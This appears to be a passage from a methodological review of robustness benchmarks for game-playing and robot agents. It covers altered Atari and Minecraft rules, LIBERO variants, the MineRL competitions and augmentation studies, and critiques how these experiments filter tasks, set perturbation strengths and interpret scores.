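Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with old Atari games in *HackAtari*. They had no access to the games' source code, so they changed the rules by overwriting values in memory while a game ran. The table gives average scores for agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and for small groups of people who had practised only on the original game.

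| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, frozen, altered game | PPO, retrained | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
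| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In the first three games, retraining restored the score almost completely, so the altered rules hadn't made the games much harder for PPO. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even the retrained agents scored nothing, although people found these versions easy. Delfosse and colleagues attribute this to the agents never having earned a reward for reaching the end of the level. Without enemies or barrels, the agents apparently had no easier way to earn points. A rule change can therefore leave a game solvable but remove the rewards a particular method learns from. An experimenter should use human players to check that the game is still solvable, and train an agent from scratch to check that the method can still learn it.

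### Simpler rules as a fair test of a frozen policy

A frozen policy can't predict a secret change of recipe, but it should still work after a change that only makes the game easier. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. If the experimenter stops all the cars, the chicken can cross by walking straight ahead. The stopped cars are visible on screen, so a player who had learned to avoid cars would have no trouble.

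Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested several kinds of agent on variations of 17 Atari games, most of them simplifications. They also recruited about 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134) for 15 of the games. Each person practised and played the original game before trying one variation. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in one where the variation added police cars, and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. IMPALA, the least affected of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

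In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's position. When the paddle stops moving, that estimate is wrong, even though the ball is still visible.

Part of the difference between people and agents comes from the experiment's design. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, whereas the agents were frozen. People also always played the variation last, after the most practice, though some may have been tired by then. The agents' drop in performance doesn't depend on this comparison, and when a game has only become easier, that drop is good evidence that the agents relied on something other than the task.

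Some agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected them. One type, which chose its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most rule changes still caused large losses for agents with object lists, so better perception alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Language-model agents and rules they already know

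Language models are trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so an altered recipe may contradict what they learned. In the Mars world with new survival and task rules, the GPT-4 agent's reward fell from 7.7 to 1.5, while the retrained DreamerV3 still earned 9.6. The world therefore wasn't much harder for an agent with no prior knowledge and plenty of practice. The comparison isn't exact, because the GPT-4 agent received text descriptions while DreamerV3 received images.

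Mars then varied the information in the agent's prompt. Giving the agent the true rules of that world raised its reward from 1.5 to 4.9. This was still below the 7.9 it scored in the original game when given the rules, so it had trouble both discovering the new rules and applying them. In the world with altered tasks, telling it the ordinary rules of Crafter lowered its reward from 5.0 to 1.8.

The standard prompt warned the agent that some game mechanics differed from Minecraft's. One version of the agent worked out that a crafting table required diamonds, but then planned to gather wood for one. A later agent tested on Mars, in *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), checks each action against a model of the world's mechanisms, which could prevent such relapses.

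Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, altered the recipes in Minecraft itself. Their agent, ADAM, doesn't know what its actions do and works out each one by experiment:

1. It performs the action several times while carrying every item discovered so far, and records what it loses and gains.
2. A language model guesses from these records which items the action requires.
3. The agent removes each of these items in turn and tries again.

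Suppose an action turns logs into planks, and the language model predicts that it requires both logs and a crafting table. The agent gets no planks when it tries the action without logs, so it keeps logs as a requirement, but it drops the table because planks still appear without one. These results don't depend on the language model's prior assumptions about planks.

Yu and Lu compared ADAM with VOYAGER, an agent that relies more on a language model's knowledge of the game. Under the normal recipes, VOYAGER took 8 steps on average to make a wooden tool and ADAM took 23. Under the altered recipes, VOYAGER took 95 steps and ADAM took 28. VOYAGER also never made an iron tool or found a diamond in its three attempts, while ADAM found a diamond in two of three.

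This comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by prior knowledge. VOYAGER receives messages about missing ingredients, and Yu and Lu left these in place even though the messages might not match the altered recipes. The agent may have been following false feedback from the game as well as its own beliefs. An experimenter who changes a recipe should check that every error message, tooltip and help text changes with it. ADAM also had an advantage, since it could begin its experiments with any items it had already discovered. ADAM's own average for an iron tool rose from 53 steps to 94, so the altered recipes may also have been harder.

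*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* tests new ingredients and new actions both separately and together. An experimenter can do the same to find out which belief an agent fails to correct.

### Tests of newer models

Mars and ADAM both used a GPT-4 model from early 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Current models are far more capable but still have difficulty with altered laws. *SciGame* (2026) has language models play games of scientific discovery with real or counterfactual laws. When the observations were adapted as the model went along, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of episodes with one group of counterfactual laws and 1.7% with another. Four fixed observations were enough to work out many of the real laws, but not the counterfactual ones.

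*SciGame* suggests that prior knowledge may keep the models from accepting the new relations. But a model can answer a question about a real law partly from memory, so four observations may never have been enough by themselves. Testing a learner with no knowledge of science would show how much of the difficulty comes from the counterfactual laws themselves.

Current models seem to have less trouble with permuted games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tic-tac-toe and Nim in new words without changing their structure. Each model played 100 games per description of tic-tac-toe. Performance hardly changed, and the hidden game's name often appeared in summaries of the models' reasoning.

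Such a result can mean that a model reasons from the rules it is given, or that it recognises tic-tac-toe and recalls how to play it. *Experience Memory*'s comparison can't fully separate these explanations, since both would produce the same moves. Changing a rule slightly as well as the description would help, because some of the recalled moves would then be wrong. In the Minecraft example, a model that recognises "florps" as logs might craft the pickaxe from memory, but it would run out of sticks if the table now required four of them.

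Other benchmarks also compare familiar and unfamiliar descriptions of the same structure. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gives models the formal rules of a game with either meaningful or obfuscated names. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from abstract puzzles and adds meaning, for example by turning the points of a graph into patients in a contact network. The second approach can test whether a story helps or distracts a model that can already solve the abstract puzzle.

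An agent can also memorise the altered game. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. Ten games repeat the same situation in every episode, while the other ten change the visible situation but keep the underlying rule. An agent that improves only in the repeated games has probably memorised a sequence of moves. A Minecraft equivalent of the changing games would keep the altered recipe for the crafting table but start each episode on a new map with different items in the inventory.

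## How to set the strength of each change and keep the test set fair

An experimenter who turns the camera has to choose how far to turn it. At 1°, every policy may score as it did before, and at 60°, every policy may score zero. Neither result helps her compare policies, and a score of zero doesn't show whether the policies failed or the task had become impossible.

Zhou and colleagues write these limits as two conditions. For factor $k$, the altered part of the task $x^{(k)}$ has to stay within a distance $\delta_k$ of the original $x$, while the altered task as a whole has to differ from the original by more than a minimum $\epsilon$:

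$$\operatorname{dist}_k(x,\,x^{(k)})\le\delta_k,\qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal{T},\,\mathcal{T}^{(k)})>\epsilon$$

Choosing $\delta_k$ is the hard part. In their tests with moved objects, pi0.5 still succeeded in some trials at distances up to about 0.4 units, twice what OpenVLA and pi0 tolerated. A single test at 0.5 units would have made the three look equally bad. Similarly, in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a fixed delay or a changed control rate left 15 of the 17 policies succeeding in 5% of trials or fewer, so the test can't rank those 15. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, managed 71.7% and 86.7%. By contrast, 12 of the 17 scored at least 90% when only the wording of the instruction changed.

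### How LIBERO-Plus selected its tasks

Fei and colleagues generated 500 altered tasks for each of LIBERO's four suites and each of seven kinds of change, 14,000 in all. To avoid ceiling effects, they ran several policies on these candidates and removed the tasks that all or a large majority of the policies had solved. This is a good reason to remove tasks when the goal is to rank policies, because a task that every policy solves doesn't help distinguish between them. They then balanced the subtypes within each kind of change, which left 10,030 tasks.

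The filter is less suitable for measuring how much damage a change does. If a policy solves a share $p$ of the candidates, and the experimenter removes a share $q$ that every policy solved, its score becomes

$$p'=\frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

LIBERO-Plus filtered out 28% of its candidates. If every policy had solved all of the removed candidates, a policy that solved 70% before filtering would solve 58% afterwards, with no change in its behaviour.

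The real drop was much smaller. If the first set of published scores covers all 14,000 candidates, as the paper's appendix implies, the ten policies averaged 52.1% on the candidates and 49.9% on the final tasks. Nine of the ten scores fell, by up to 3.9 points. Most of the average drop comes from the new mix of tasks. Lighting and background, two of the easier categories, lost 43% and 46% of their tasks, while the others lost 20% to 24%. Average scores within those two categories rose by 6.1 and 4.0 points. Removing easy tasks would have lowered these averages, so the balancing step may have removed many hard ones.

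Even a small shift matters when someone subtracts a policy's score on the altered set from its score on ordinary LIBERO, because only the altered set went through the filter. Publishing the scores on all the candidates as well would solve this.

Fei and colleagues next sorted the tasks into difficulty levels, using OpenVLA-OFT, pi0, pi0-FAST and UniVLA. Level 1 holds the tasks that all four solved, level 2 those that three solved, and so on down to level 5, which none solved. The average success of these four policies at level $\ell$ is therefore

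$$\frac{5-\ell}{4}$$

or 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, whatever the tasks are like. Suppose that 1,600 tasks are all equally hard, and each policy solves each task half of the time, independently of the others. On average, 100 tasks land in level 1, 400 in level 2, 600 in level 3, 400 in level 4 and 100 in level 5. A graph of these results falls steeply from 100% to zero, but if the experimenter ran the policies again, they would score 50% at every level.

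Tasks do differ in difficulty, so a second run on LIBERO-Plus would probably still show a decline, but a less steep one. The decline is better evidence for policies that weren't used to sort the tasks, such as NORA and WorldVLA, than for RIPT-VLA, which is built on OpenVLA-OFT and may well fail on the same tasks.

These levels don't measure the strength of the change either. A level 5 camera task may involve a small movement that happened to hide the bowl. (The noise settings also have levels 1 to 5, but those do refer to strength.) The task file names include the camera parameters, so anyone could regroup the camera tasks by angle. But the filter has probably removed more tasks at small angles than at large ones, so a fair curve would need the discarded candidates too.

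### Scales based on physical parameters

The alternative is to fix the strengths in degrees, centimetres or percent before any policy runs. *LIBERO-RIG* does this for 11 properties of the robot and its cameras. The table shows the settings for three of them. The last column gives the average success of eight policies across all 11 properties.

| Level | Camera turned | Camera moved around the scene | Robot base moved and turned | Success |
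|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2° | 5° | 1 cm, 2° | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 10° | 2 cm, 5° | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 20° | 5 cm, 10° | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 35° | 10 cm, 15° | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 50° | 15 cm, 25° | 50.9% |

The scale runs from settings that have almost no effect to settings where about half of the trials fail, so most policies begin to fail somewhere along it. This lets the group report the strongest setting that a policy passes before its first failure, with 80% success as one of the pass marks. By that measure, pi0.5 tolerates a camera turned by 15° and OpenVLA-OFT tolerates 5°. These figures are more useful than an average because a laboratory can compare them directly with how far its own cameras shift.

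Level 3 for the camera is not equivalent to level 3 for the robot base, though. *SEAR* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test robot agents, notes that the same level can differ in physical severity between factors and that the settings are not measurements of real-world drift. Some parameters don't rise or fall steadily with the level. The control rates for levels 1 to 5 are 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 actions a second, compared with 20 in training. On one suite, pi0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of trials at level 4 and 90.4% at level 5.

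Fixed settings can still be too weak or too strong. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, covering 10%, 20% and 40% of the image worked well as a scale, because pi0.5's score fell to 62%, 45% and 21.5%. But pi0.5 scored 74%, 75% and 74.5% at the three brightness settings, so the test needed a stronger one. With motion blur, UniVLA scored only 4% at the weakest setting, so it needed weaker ones. TBD-VLA lost 30 points at the weakest setting and hardly any more at the strongest, so it needed stronger ones.

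The experimenter can find such problems with little effort by running a short pilot. She can try a wide range of strengths on a few tasks, then keep about five that range from no visible effect to severe failure. It is better to use policies that won't be in the final comparison, because strengths tuned to one policy's weaknesses favour its rivals. After the pilot, she should keep the settings fixed and report the results at every level, including those that had no effect.

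The LIBERO variants now differ a good deal in these choices:

| Benchmark | How it sets the strength | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Parameter ranges, then levels based on four policies' successes | 10,030 tasks |
| *LIBERO-RIG* | Five physical settings for each of 11 factors | 210 conditions with 500 episodes each |
| LIBERO-MOR | Three fixed settings for each of 22 perturbations | 13,200 altered episodes and 200 unaltered ones |
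| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Settings chosen task by task for 42 kinds of change | 335 altered tasks |
| LIBERO-MAX | Eight events during the episode, each compared with a run without it | Two runs of every case |

*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes the last of these, along with six community additions to LIBERO-PRO. Each addition has only one strength, so it can't show where a policy begins to fail. In one, for example, the target object starts 18 cm away and rotated by 45°. LIBERO-MAX runs both versions of a case from the same start state with the same random seed, which isolates the effect of the event. However, its scenes already contain a change from LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus, and if a policy fails because of that change, the event can't make its result any worse.

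### Showing that an altered task can still be solved

A changed task has to be physically possible, and the policy's inputs have to contain enough information to do it. Many checks cover only the physical part. In one condition of *LIBERO-RIG*, the robot executes every commanded motion rotated by up to 25°, as if someone had calibrated it wrongly. If $R(v)$ is a rotation by angle $v$ about the vertical axis, the group corrects each recorded action before replaying it:

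$$a_{\text{comp}}=R(-v)\,a_{\text{demo}}$$

The robot's fault then cancels the correction. These replays succeeded 93% to 107% as often as ordinary ones (values above 100% are due to chance), so the arm can do the task despite the fault. But the replay program had the angle in advance, while a policy has to infer it from how the hand drifts off course.

A new lamp or camera position may prevent the policy from seeing what it needs. To check this for cameras, the group played back a demonstration under every altered camera and counted how many pixels each important object covered. In 5% of the camera episodes, at least one such object was visible in fewer than one frame in twenty. This leaves many failures that hidden objects don't explain. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23% on one suite when the camera was moved by 35°, although no important object was hidden to that extent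 in any of those episodes.

The most complete check is to have an expert do the task with the same altered input as the policy. For example, a person could steer the arm while looking only at the altered camera images. Human players of the altered Atari games and of Mars provided this kind of evidence for rule changes.

A successful check shows that a task is still possible after a change, but a failed check is only weak evidence that it is impossible. For changes to the control rate, the robot's base and the table height, the researchers used a scripted controller that followed the demonstrated path and corrected its position at each step. It failed to certify 30 groups of episodes as possible. In 29 of them, at least one policy reached 30% or more of its normal success rate, so the tasks were possible and the controller was too weak. The last group was hard, but four policies succeeded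 in it a total of 20 times.

The group first planned to drop the conditions the controller couldn't solve. Dropping them raised the average scores of four policies by 0.007 to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, helped the less robust policies more, and reversed the ranking of pi0 and pi0.5 for table height. This is the same selection effect as in action replay, because the controller tends to fail where the policies do. The final benchmark counts all 210 conditions and lists the checks beside them. Anyone who removes a task should have a specific reason, such as an object outside every camera's view, and should apply it before looking at the policies' scores.

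LIBERO-Plus filters out tasks that are too easy but describes no filter for impossible ones. In later results, a policy trained on altered data solved 92.8% of the camera tasks, so most of those are possible. For tasks that change the robot's starting pose, the best score in the original paper is 46.2%, so it is unclear how many of the rest can be solved.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* relies on manual review. Its rules require, for instance, that a new obstacle leave a collision-free route and that a narrower opening still have room for the object. In each of six rounds, the authors ran pi0.5 twice on all 1,648 altered tasks and watched the videos, which came to 19,776 in total and lasted more than 82 hours. They corrected or removed the tasks that looked wrong.

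Watching pi0.5 attempt a task is a good way to catch a floating bowl or an event that never triggers. It is less useful for showing that the task is possible, because pi0.5 often fails. In one group of tasks, an object blocks the place where the robot has to put its load. Sixteen policies never succeeded on these tasks, while LingBot-VA succeeded every time. This seems to prove that the tasks are possible, but such an extreme difference is also a reason to check that the obstacle really appeared in LingBot-VA's runs.

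Another result suggests a fault that the review may have missed. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of trials when the fit between an object and its container changed, and in 87% to 99% when an object changed colour. With both changes together, all five scored between 9% and 13%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* takes this as evidence that robustness to single changes doesn't ensure robustness to combined ones. But a policy that solved one of the eight tasks every time and failed the rest would score 12.5%, so all five may have solved the same task and failed the other seven. Two other combinations that include the new fit gave nearly the same scores. The six rounds of review covered only the single changes. Having a person attempt the tasks with the combined changes would show whether those seven can be completed.

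### Keeping the altered training data away from the test

An altered test set doesn't measure generalisation if the policy has trained on nearly the same alterations. Fei and colleagues avoided exact overlap by using different textures and lamp settings for training, but their training cameras were only 5° from the test cameras, which is about 9 cm at a distance of one metre.

Most policies can handle a 5° shift from the training cameras without any help. In *LIBERO-RIG*, moving the camera by 5° and changing its distance by 5% lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success only from 96.6% to about 94%, even though this version had trained on the standard view alone. A high score on such a small shift therefore mostly measures interpolation.

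The experimenter can check for this by calculating, for each test setting $v$, the distance to the nearest setting in the training set $U$:

$$h(v)=\min_{u\in U}\,|v-u|$$

If success is high where $h$ is small and drops as $h$ grows, the average depends mainly on how closely she happened to space the two sets. To test something harder than interpolation, she has to hold out more than individual settings:

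| What to hold out | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| A type of factor | Train with new lighting and textures, test with moved cameras | The benefit carries over to a kind of change that was not in training |
| A range | Train with cameras up to 15° away, test from 30° to 50° | The policy copes beyond the strengths it trained on |
| Source scenes | Train on altered versions of some scenes, test the same changes in others | The benefit doesn't depend on having seen that scene altered |

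A policy can look robust to every change its training covered but not to others, so it is useful to hold out a type of factor from training and test on it. For example, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data did no better than the standard version when the wrist camera moved, a change its training didn't include.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* splits its data by task. It uses two randomly chosen tasks from each of the four suites for evaluation, which gives 8 evaluation tasks and 32 training tasks, and applies the same kinds of change to both sets. There are 335 altered versions for evaluation and 1,313 for training, with 30 recorded trajectories for each training version.

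This split doesn't fully separate training from evaluation. The published policies may already have trained on the unaltered versions of the evaluation tasks. When the group trained pi0.5 further, they mixed in 20 unaltered demonstrations from each of the 40 tasks, including the eight reserved for evaluation, so those eight were new to the policy only in their altered form. The ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite also share one arrangement of objects, so a policy trained on eight of them has seen the scene of the other two. A strict split by source scene would keep all recordings from a scene, altered or not, on the same side.

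## How to test a learning method by retraining it on altered data

Retraining on altered data tests a learning method together with its data, rather than a finished policy. If the test environment is altered in the same way as the training data, the experiment shows whether the method can still learn the task. If the experimenter mixes altered copies into ordinary training data, the experiment shows whether the added variety helps, and against which changes.

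### The 2019 MineRL final

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers retrained competitors' entries on re-rendered human play. The task was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. In the first round, teams trained their own agents and could submit up to 25 of them. The 13 best teams that had followed the rules went on to the final, where each could submit up to five learning procedures instead of trained agents.

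The organisers trained each procedure from random weights for six days, with a limit of 8 million game frames, or about 110 hours of play. They deleted every submitted file larger than 4 MB so that no team could submit a trained network. They also used a texture pack that no team had seen and perturbed the action space. Teams could check their code beforehand on a separate validation texture pack.

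Six teams appear in the published results of both rounds. A score is the average reward over 100 episodes.

| Team | First round | Final | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDS | 29.62 | 61.61 | +31.99 |
| i4DS | 23.96 | 40.80 | +16.84 |
| mc_rl | 27.43 | 42.41 | +14.98 |
| TD240 | 17.12 | 15.19 | −1.93 |
| UEFDRL | 21.70 | 17.90 | −3.80 |
| CraftRL | 33.15 | 23.81 | −9.34 |
| Average | 25.5 | 33.6 | +8.1 |

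Milani and colleagues point out that the three best teams averaged 44.33 in the first round and 48.27 in the final, despite the new textures. But these averages compare different teams, because none of the first round's top three is among the nine finalists with published scores, perhaps because they broke a rule or did badly after retraining. The average of the nine published scores fell from 31.77 to 25.84. The average rose among the six teams in the table, but three teams improved and three got worse, and CDS alone accounts for about two thirds of the net gain.

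Some of the smaller differences may be luck. Rewards roughly double at each milestone, so an agent that reaches the iron ingot collects 291 points. One such episode in 100 adds almost 3 points to the average, which is more than TD240 lost.

### Why these scores don't measure the effect of the textures

Let $J_r(\mathcal{A})$ be the score of an agent that procedure $\mathcal{A}$ has trained on demonstrations and a game rendered under setting $r$. To measure how much the new setting harms the procedure, the experimenter has to run the same code under both settings and average over training runs:

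$$G_{\text{method}}=\mathbb{E}\big[J_{r_0}(\mathcal{A})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[J_{r_1}(\mathcal{A})\big]$$

The published scores give something else for each team:

$$\max_{i\le 25}J_{r_0}(\mathcal{A}_i)\;-\;\max_{j\le 5}J_{r_1}(\mathcal{A}'_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_i$ stands for the team's first-round entries and $\mathcal{A}'_j$ for its entries in the final. The code differed because teams kept improving it between rounds. CDS may have doubled its score with a better algorithm despite losing points to the textures, but the table doesn't show whether this happened.

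Taking the best entry also inflates both scores, by different amounts. Suppose a procedure's scores are normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of five runs is then on average about 12 points above the procedure's true mean, and the best of 25 about 20 points above. The actual entries weren't identical, so these figures are only a rough guide to the inflation.

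The textures and the action space also changed together, and no run in the final used the original textures. Separating the two effects would take four conditions (old and new textures, each with normal and perturbed actions), or 72 machine-days per team with three runs per condition. A smaller test would have been to train each finalist's best entry once more with the original textures and the perturbed actions. For 13 teams, this would have added 78 machine-days to the final's maximum of 390. A single run is weak evidence about one team, but the average over 13 would have been informative.

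The organisers had planned something close to this. In their proposal for the 2019 contest, *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) intended to retrain the 20 best first-round entries on a validation rendering, and then again on the held-out one. That would have given 20 pairs of scores, each from unchanged code. They wanted to catch cheating and fill the final's first leaderboard, but the pairs would also have measured the effect of the rendering. In Milani and colleagues' account of the competition, the organisers retrained entries only in the final.

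The team mc_rl came second with an agent trained entirely on human demonstrations, without any practice in the game. The agent could only have learned what the new textures looked like from re-rendered recordings. This shows that an imitation learner trained on re-rendered play can be competitive.

### What the organisers concluded, and the 2020 contest

A successful retraining run shows that the code works on someone else's machine and can learn from one new set of textures. Houghton and colleagues wrote that retraining on a new texture "guarantees that their submissions are reproducible and robust to perturbations", which is too strong. When only the best of five runs counts, a success doesn't show that a sixth run would succeed. "Robust" can only refer to the learning procedure here, because every agent trained on the textures it faced in the test.

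Milani and colleagues were satisfied with the new textures as a way to encourage generalisation and enforce the rules, but less satisfied with the treatment of actions. The nine best teams had all simplified the action space by hand, for example by removing actions that human players almost never used. The organisers therefore used obfuscated codes to hide the meaning of the actions for the 2020 contest.

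In 2020, the organisers allowed four days of training instead of six and averaged scores over 200 episodes. Five teams have published scores from both rounds, and again some rose and others fell. HelloWorld rose from 19.84 to 39.55 and michal_opanowicz from 9.29 to 13.29, while NoActionWasted fell from 16.48 to 12.79 and BeepBoop from 3.11 to 1.97. The winner, cit-ec.de, rose from 6.40 to 72.51, but it had switched from a track that allowed only imitation to one that also allowed practice in the game, so its elevenfold improvement has little to do with textures.

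The top nine scores in the final averaged 16.42, compared with 25.84 a year earlier. The 2020 average includes two zeros because only seven teams scored above zero. The difference does not measure the effect of obfuscation, because the training time was shorter, the teams were different, and Guss and colleagues suspect that the pandemic reduced the number of submissions. The winner's score was also higher than in 2019.

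Guss and colleagues concluded that the obfuscation had completely prevented teams from shaping actions and engineering features by hand. This is plausible, although teams could still get back a menu of actions by clustering the codes. They also described the entries that did well in the final as robust to the changed game and certifiably reproducible. Their claim about robustness is partly circular, because they took a good final score as proof that the changes did little harm. A full account of the failures would help in judging reproducibility. In the first round, 36 teams scored above zero and qualified for the final, but only seven scored above zero there. The other 29 may have dropped out, or their code may have failed to learn when someone else ran it.

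### Adding altered copies to the training data

Competition organisers want to know whether a method still works when the data changes, but robotics researchers more often want to know whether training on altered copies improves a policy. Fei and colleagues tested this by taking the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites and training it for another 100,000 steps on the LIBERO-Plus training set, which contains more than 20,000 replayed demonstrations.

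The gains are hard to compare directly because a policy that already succeeds 93% of the time can't improve by 37 points. The fourth column therefore gives the share of the original failures that disappeared.

| Change in the test | Before | After | Failures removed | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% | Yes |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 32% | Yes |
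| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% | Added objects, but no moved targets |
| Instruction wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% | Yes |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% | No |

The training set didn't vary the robot's starting pose, probably because the recorded movements would miss the object if the arm began somewhere else. The starting pose was therefore an accidental held-out factor, and performance when it changed improved least by this measure. This supports the view that altered copies help mainly against the kinds of change they contain. Fei and colleagues' description of the result as robustness to a wide range of unseen variations is true of the exact settings, but most of the kinds of variation had appeared in training.

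Even the 8.6-point gain for starting poses isn't clear evidence of transfer. The improved policy had 100,000 more training steps than the comparison policy, and longer training on the ordinary demonstrations might have produced some of the gain. The same doubt applies to every row, though extra steps alone seem very unlikely to remove 84% of the failures under camera changes.

Wang's 2025 study is more complete because it tested each kind of augmentation against every kind of change. It trained diffusion policies for six simulated tasks, using one type of variation at a time. The camera version used 100 viewpoints around the robot, and the texture version used 17 tabletop patterns. The table shows average success rates in percent, with results in bold where the training and test changes match.

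| Test change | No augmentation | Camera | Light | Texture | Table height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 25 | **77** | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| Light | 56 | 28 | **76** | 45 | 63 |
| Texture | 12 | 8 | 16 | **75** | 18 |
| Table height | 50 | 17 | 53 | 39 | **73** |

Augmenting the training data with the same type of change as the test raised success by an average of about 40 percentage points. Of the 12 combinations in which the augmentation and test differed, five raised success, by at most 7 points, and seven lowered it. Camera augmentation lowered it most, from 56% to 28% under new lighting and from 50% to 17% with new table heights. According to the study's abstract, applying any form of randomisation enhances generalisation, but these figures support that only when the test contains the same type of change as the augmentation.

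The camera-trained policies may have been worse at the tasks in general, not at handling light in particular, because they had to learn the tasks from 100 viewpoints instead of one. Their success rate in the ordinary scene would show whether this is so, but the published results for that scene cover only the policies trained without augmentation. If the camera-trained policies also succeeded about 28% of the time there, the new lighting did not lower their success rate. Anyone who trains on altered data should also report results on the unaltered test.

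### Generated views compared with true ones

Generated camera views can contain errors that affect the policy trained on them. In a simulator, an experimenter can isolate the effect of these errors by also training on true views from the same positions, as with reconstructed scenes.

Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Embody4D*. Embody4D is a video model that redraws a single-camera robot video from another viewpoint. It estimates the scene's depth and projects the recorded pixels into the new view. Then, for each region, it copies the projected pixels, repairs them or fills in something new. The group used it to make extra views of LIBERO's demonstrations, turned 20° to 40° sideways or 10° to 20° up or down, or moved 10 to 20 cm closer or further away. They then trained pi0.5 on the original data alone, on that data plus generated views, and on that data plus true views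 from the same positions.

| LIBERO-Plus test | Original data | With generated views | With true views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 64.8% | 86.8% | 81.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 71.8% | 50.7% | 55.9% |
| Instruction wording | 83.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| Light | 93.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Background | 92.2% | 82.5% | 78.9% |
| Image noise | 78.8% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| Object layout | 85.5% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
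| Total | 81.4% | 77.0% | 77.0% |

The generated views worked about as well as the true ones, and slightly better for camera changes. Tu and colleagues suggest that small flaws in the generated views, such as jitter and altered backgrounds, added useful variation. That may be so, but the 5-point difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

Both kinds of extra view lowered the overall score. Success from new starting poses fell by 21 points with generated views and by 16 with true ones, so faults in the generated images can't be the main cause. Tu and colleagues regard the losses as expected because the augmentation varied only the viewpoint. That would explain why the other scores didn't rise, but not why they fell. Perhaps the policy had less capacity or training time left for everything else, or further training on LIBERO made pi0.5 lose some of what it had learned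 from other robots. Giving a policy the same amount of extra training on unmodified copies would help to decide between these explanations.

(The drop in the total is also a little smaller than it looks. The 81.4% is a plain average of the seven categories, whereas the other two totals appear to weight them by their number of tasks. With that weighting, the first total is about 80.3%.)

On standard LIBERO, the three policies scored 96.9%, 95.8% and 96.1%, so the usual benchmark hid almost all of this.

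The group also tested a real robot arm on five tasks, with ten trials of each. The policy with an extra view generated by Embody4D succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 32% for the policy without one. When two other video models generated the view, success was 46% and 30%. The policies with an extra view received it during the test as well as in training, so the result measures the value of an extra input. It can't be compared with the LIBERO experiment, which used generated views only as training data.

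### When more variety makes a shortcut

Adding viewpoints can hurt generalisation. If ten tasks are each recorded from a different camera position, a policy can identify the task from the viewpoint without using the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this case in LIBERO. They trained MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, once on data from two viewpoints and once on data with a separate viewpoint for each of the ten tasks. The second policy never succeeded on pairings of task and viewpoint that it hadn't trained on.

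They also worked out how strongly an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the viewpoint, can be tied to a relevant one $u$, such as the bowl's position. Their measure is

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a factor in bits, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The measure is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Take two equally large sets of recordings that have no positions and no viewpoints in common, and suppose that position and viewpoint vary independently within each set. Then

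$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of both factors in both sets. With one position and one viewpoint in each set, $C=0$ and the measure is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the measure falls to a third. But the mutual information is exactly one bit in both cases, because the viewpoint still gives away which set a recording belongs to. More variety within the sets makes the shortcut less useful without removing it.

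Overlap between the sets can remove it. Let $C_{\text{overlap}}$ be the total probability, in both sets, of the positions and viewpoints they share. It ranges from 0 to 4, and the paper derives the bound

$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-C_{\text{overlap}}}{C+4-C_{\text{overlap}}}$$

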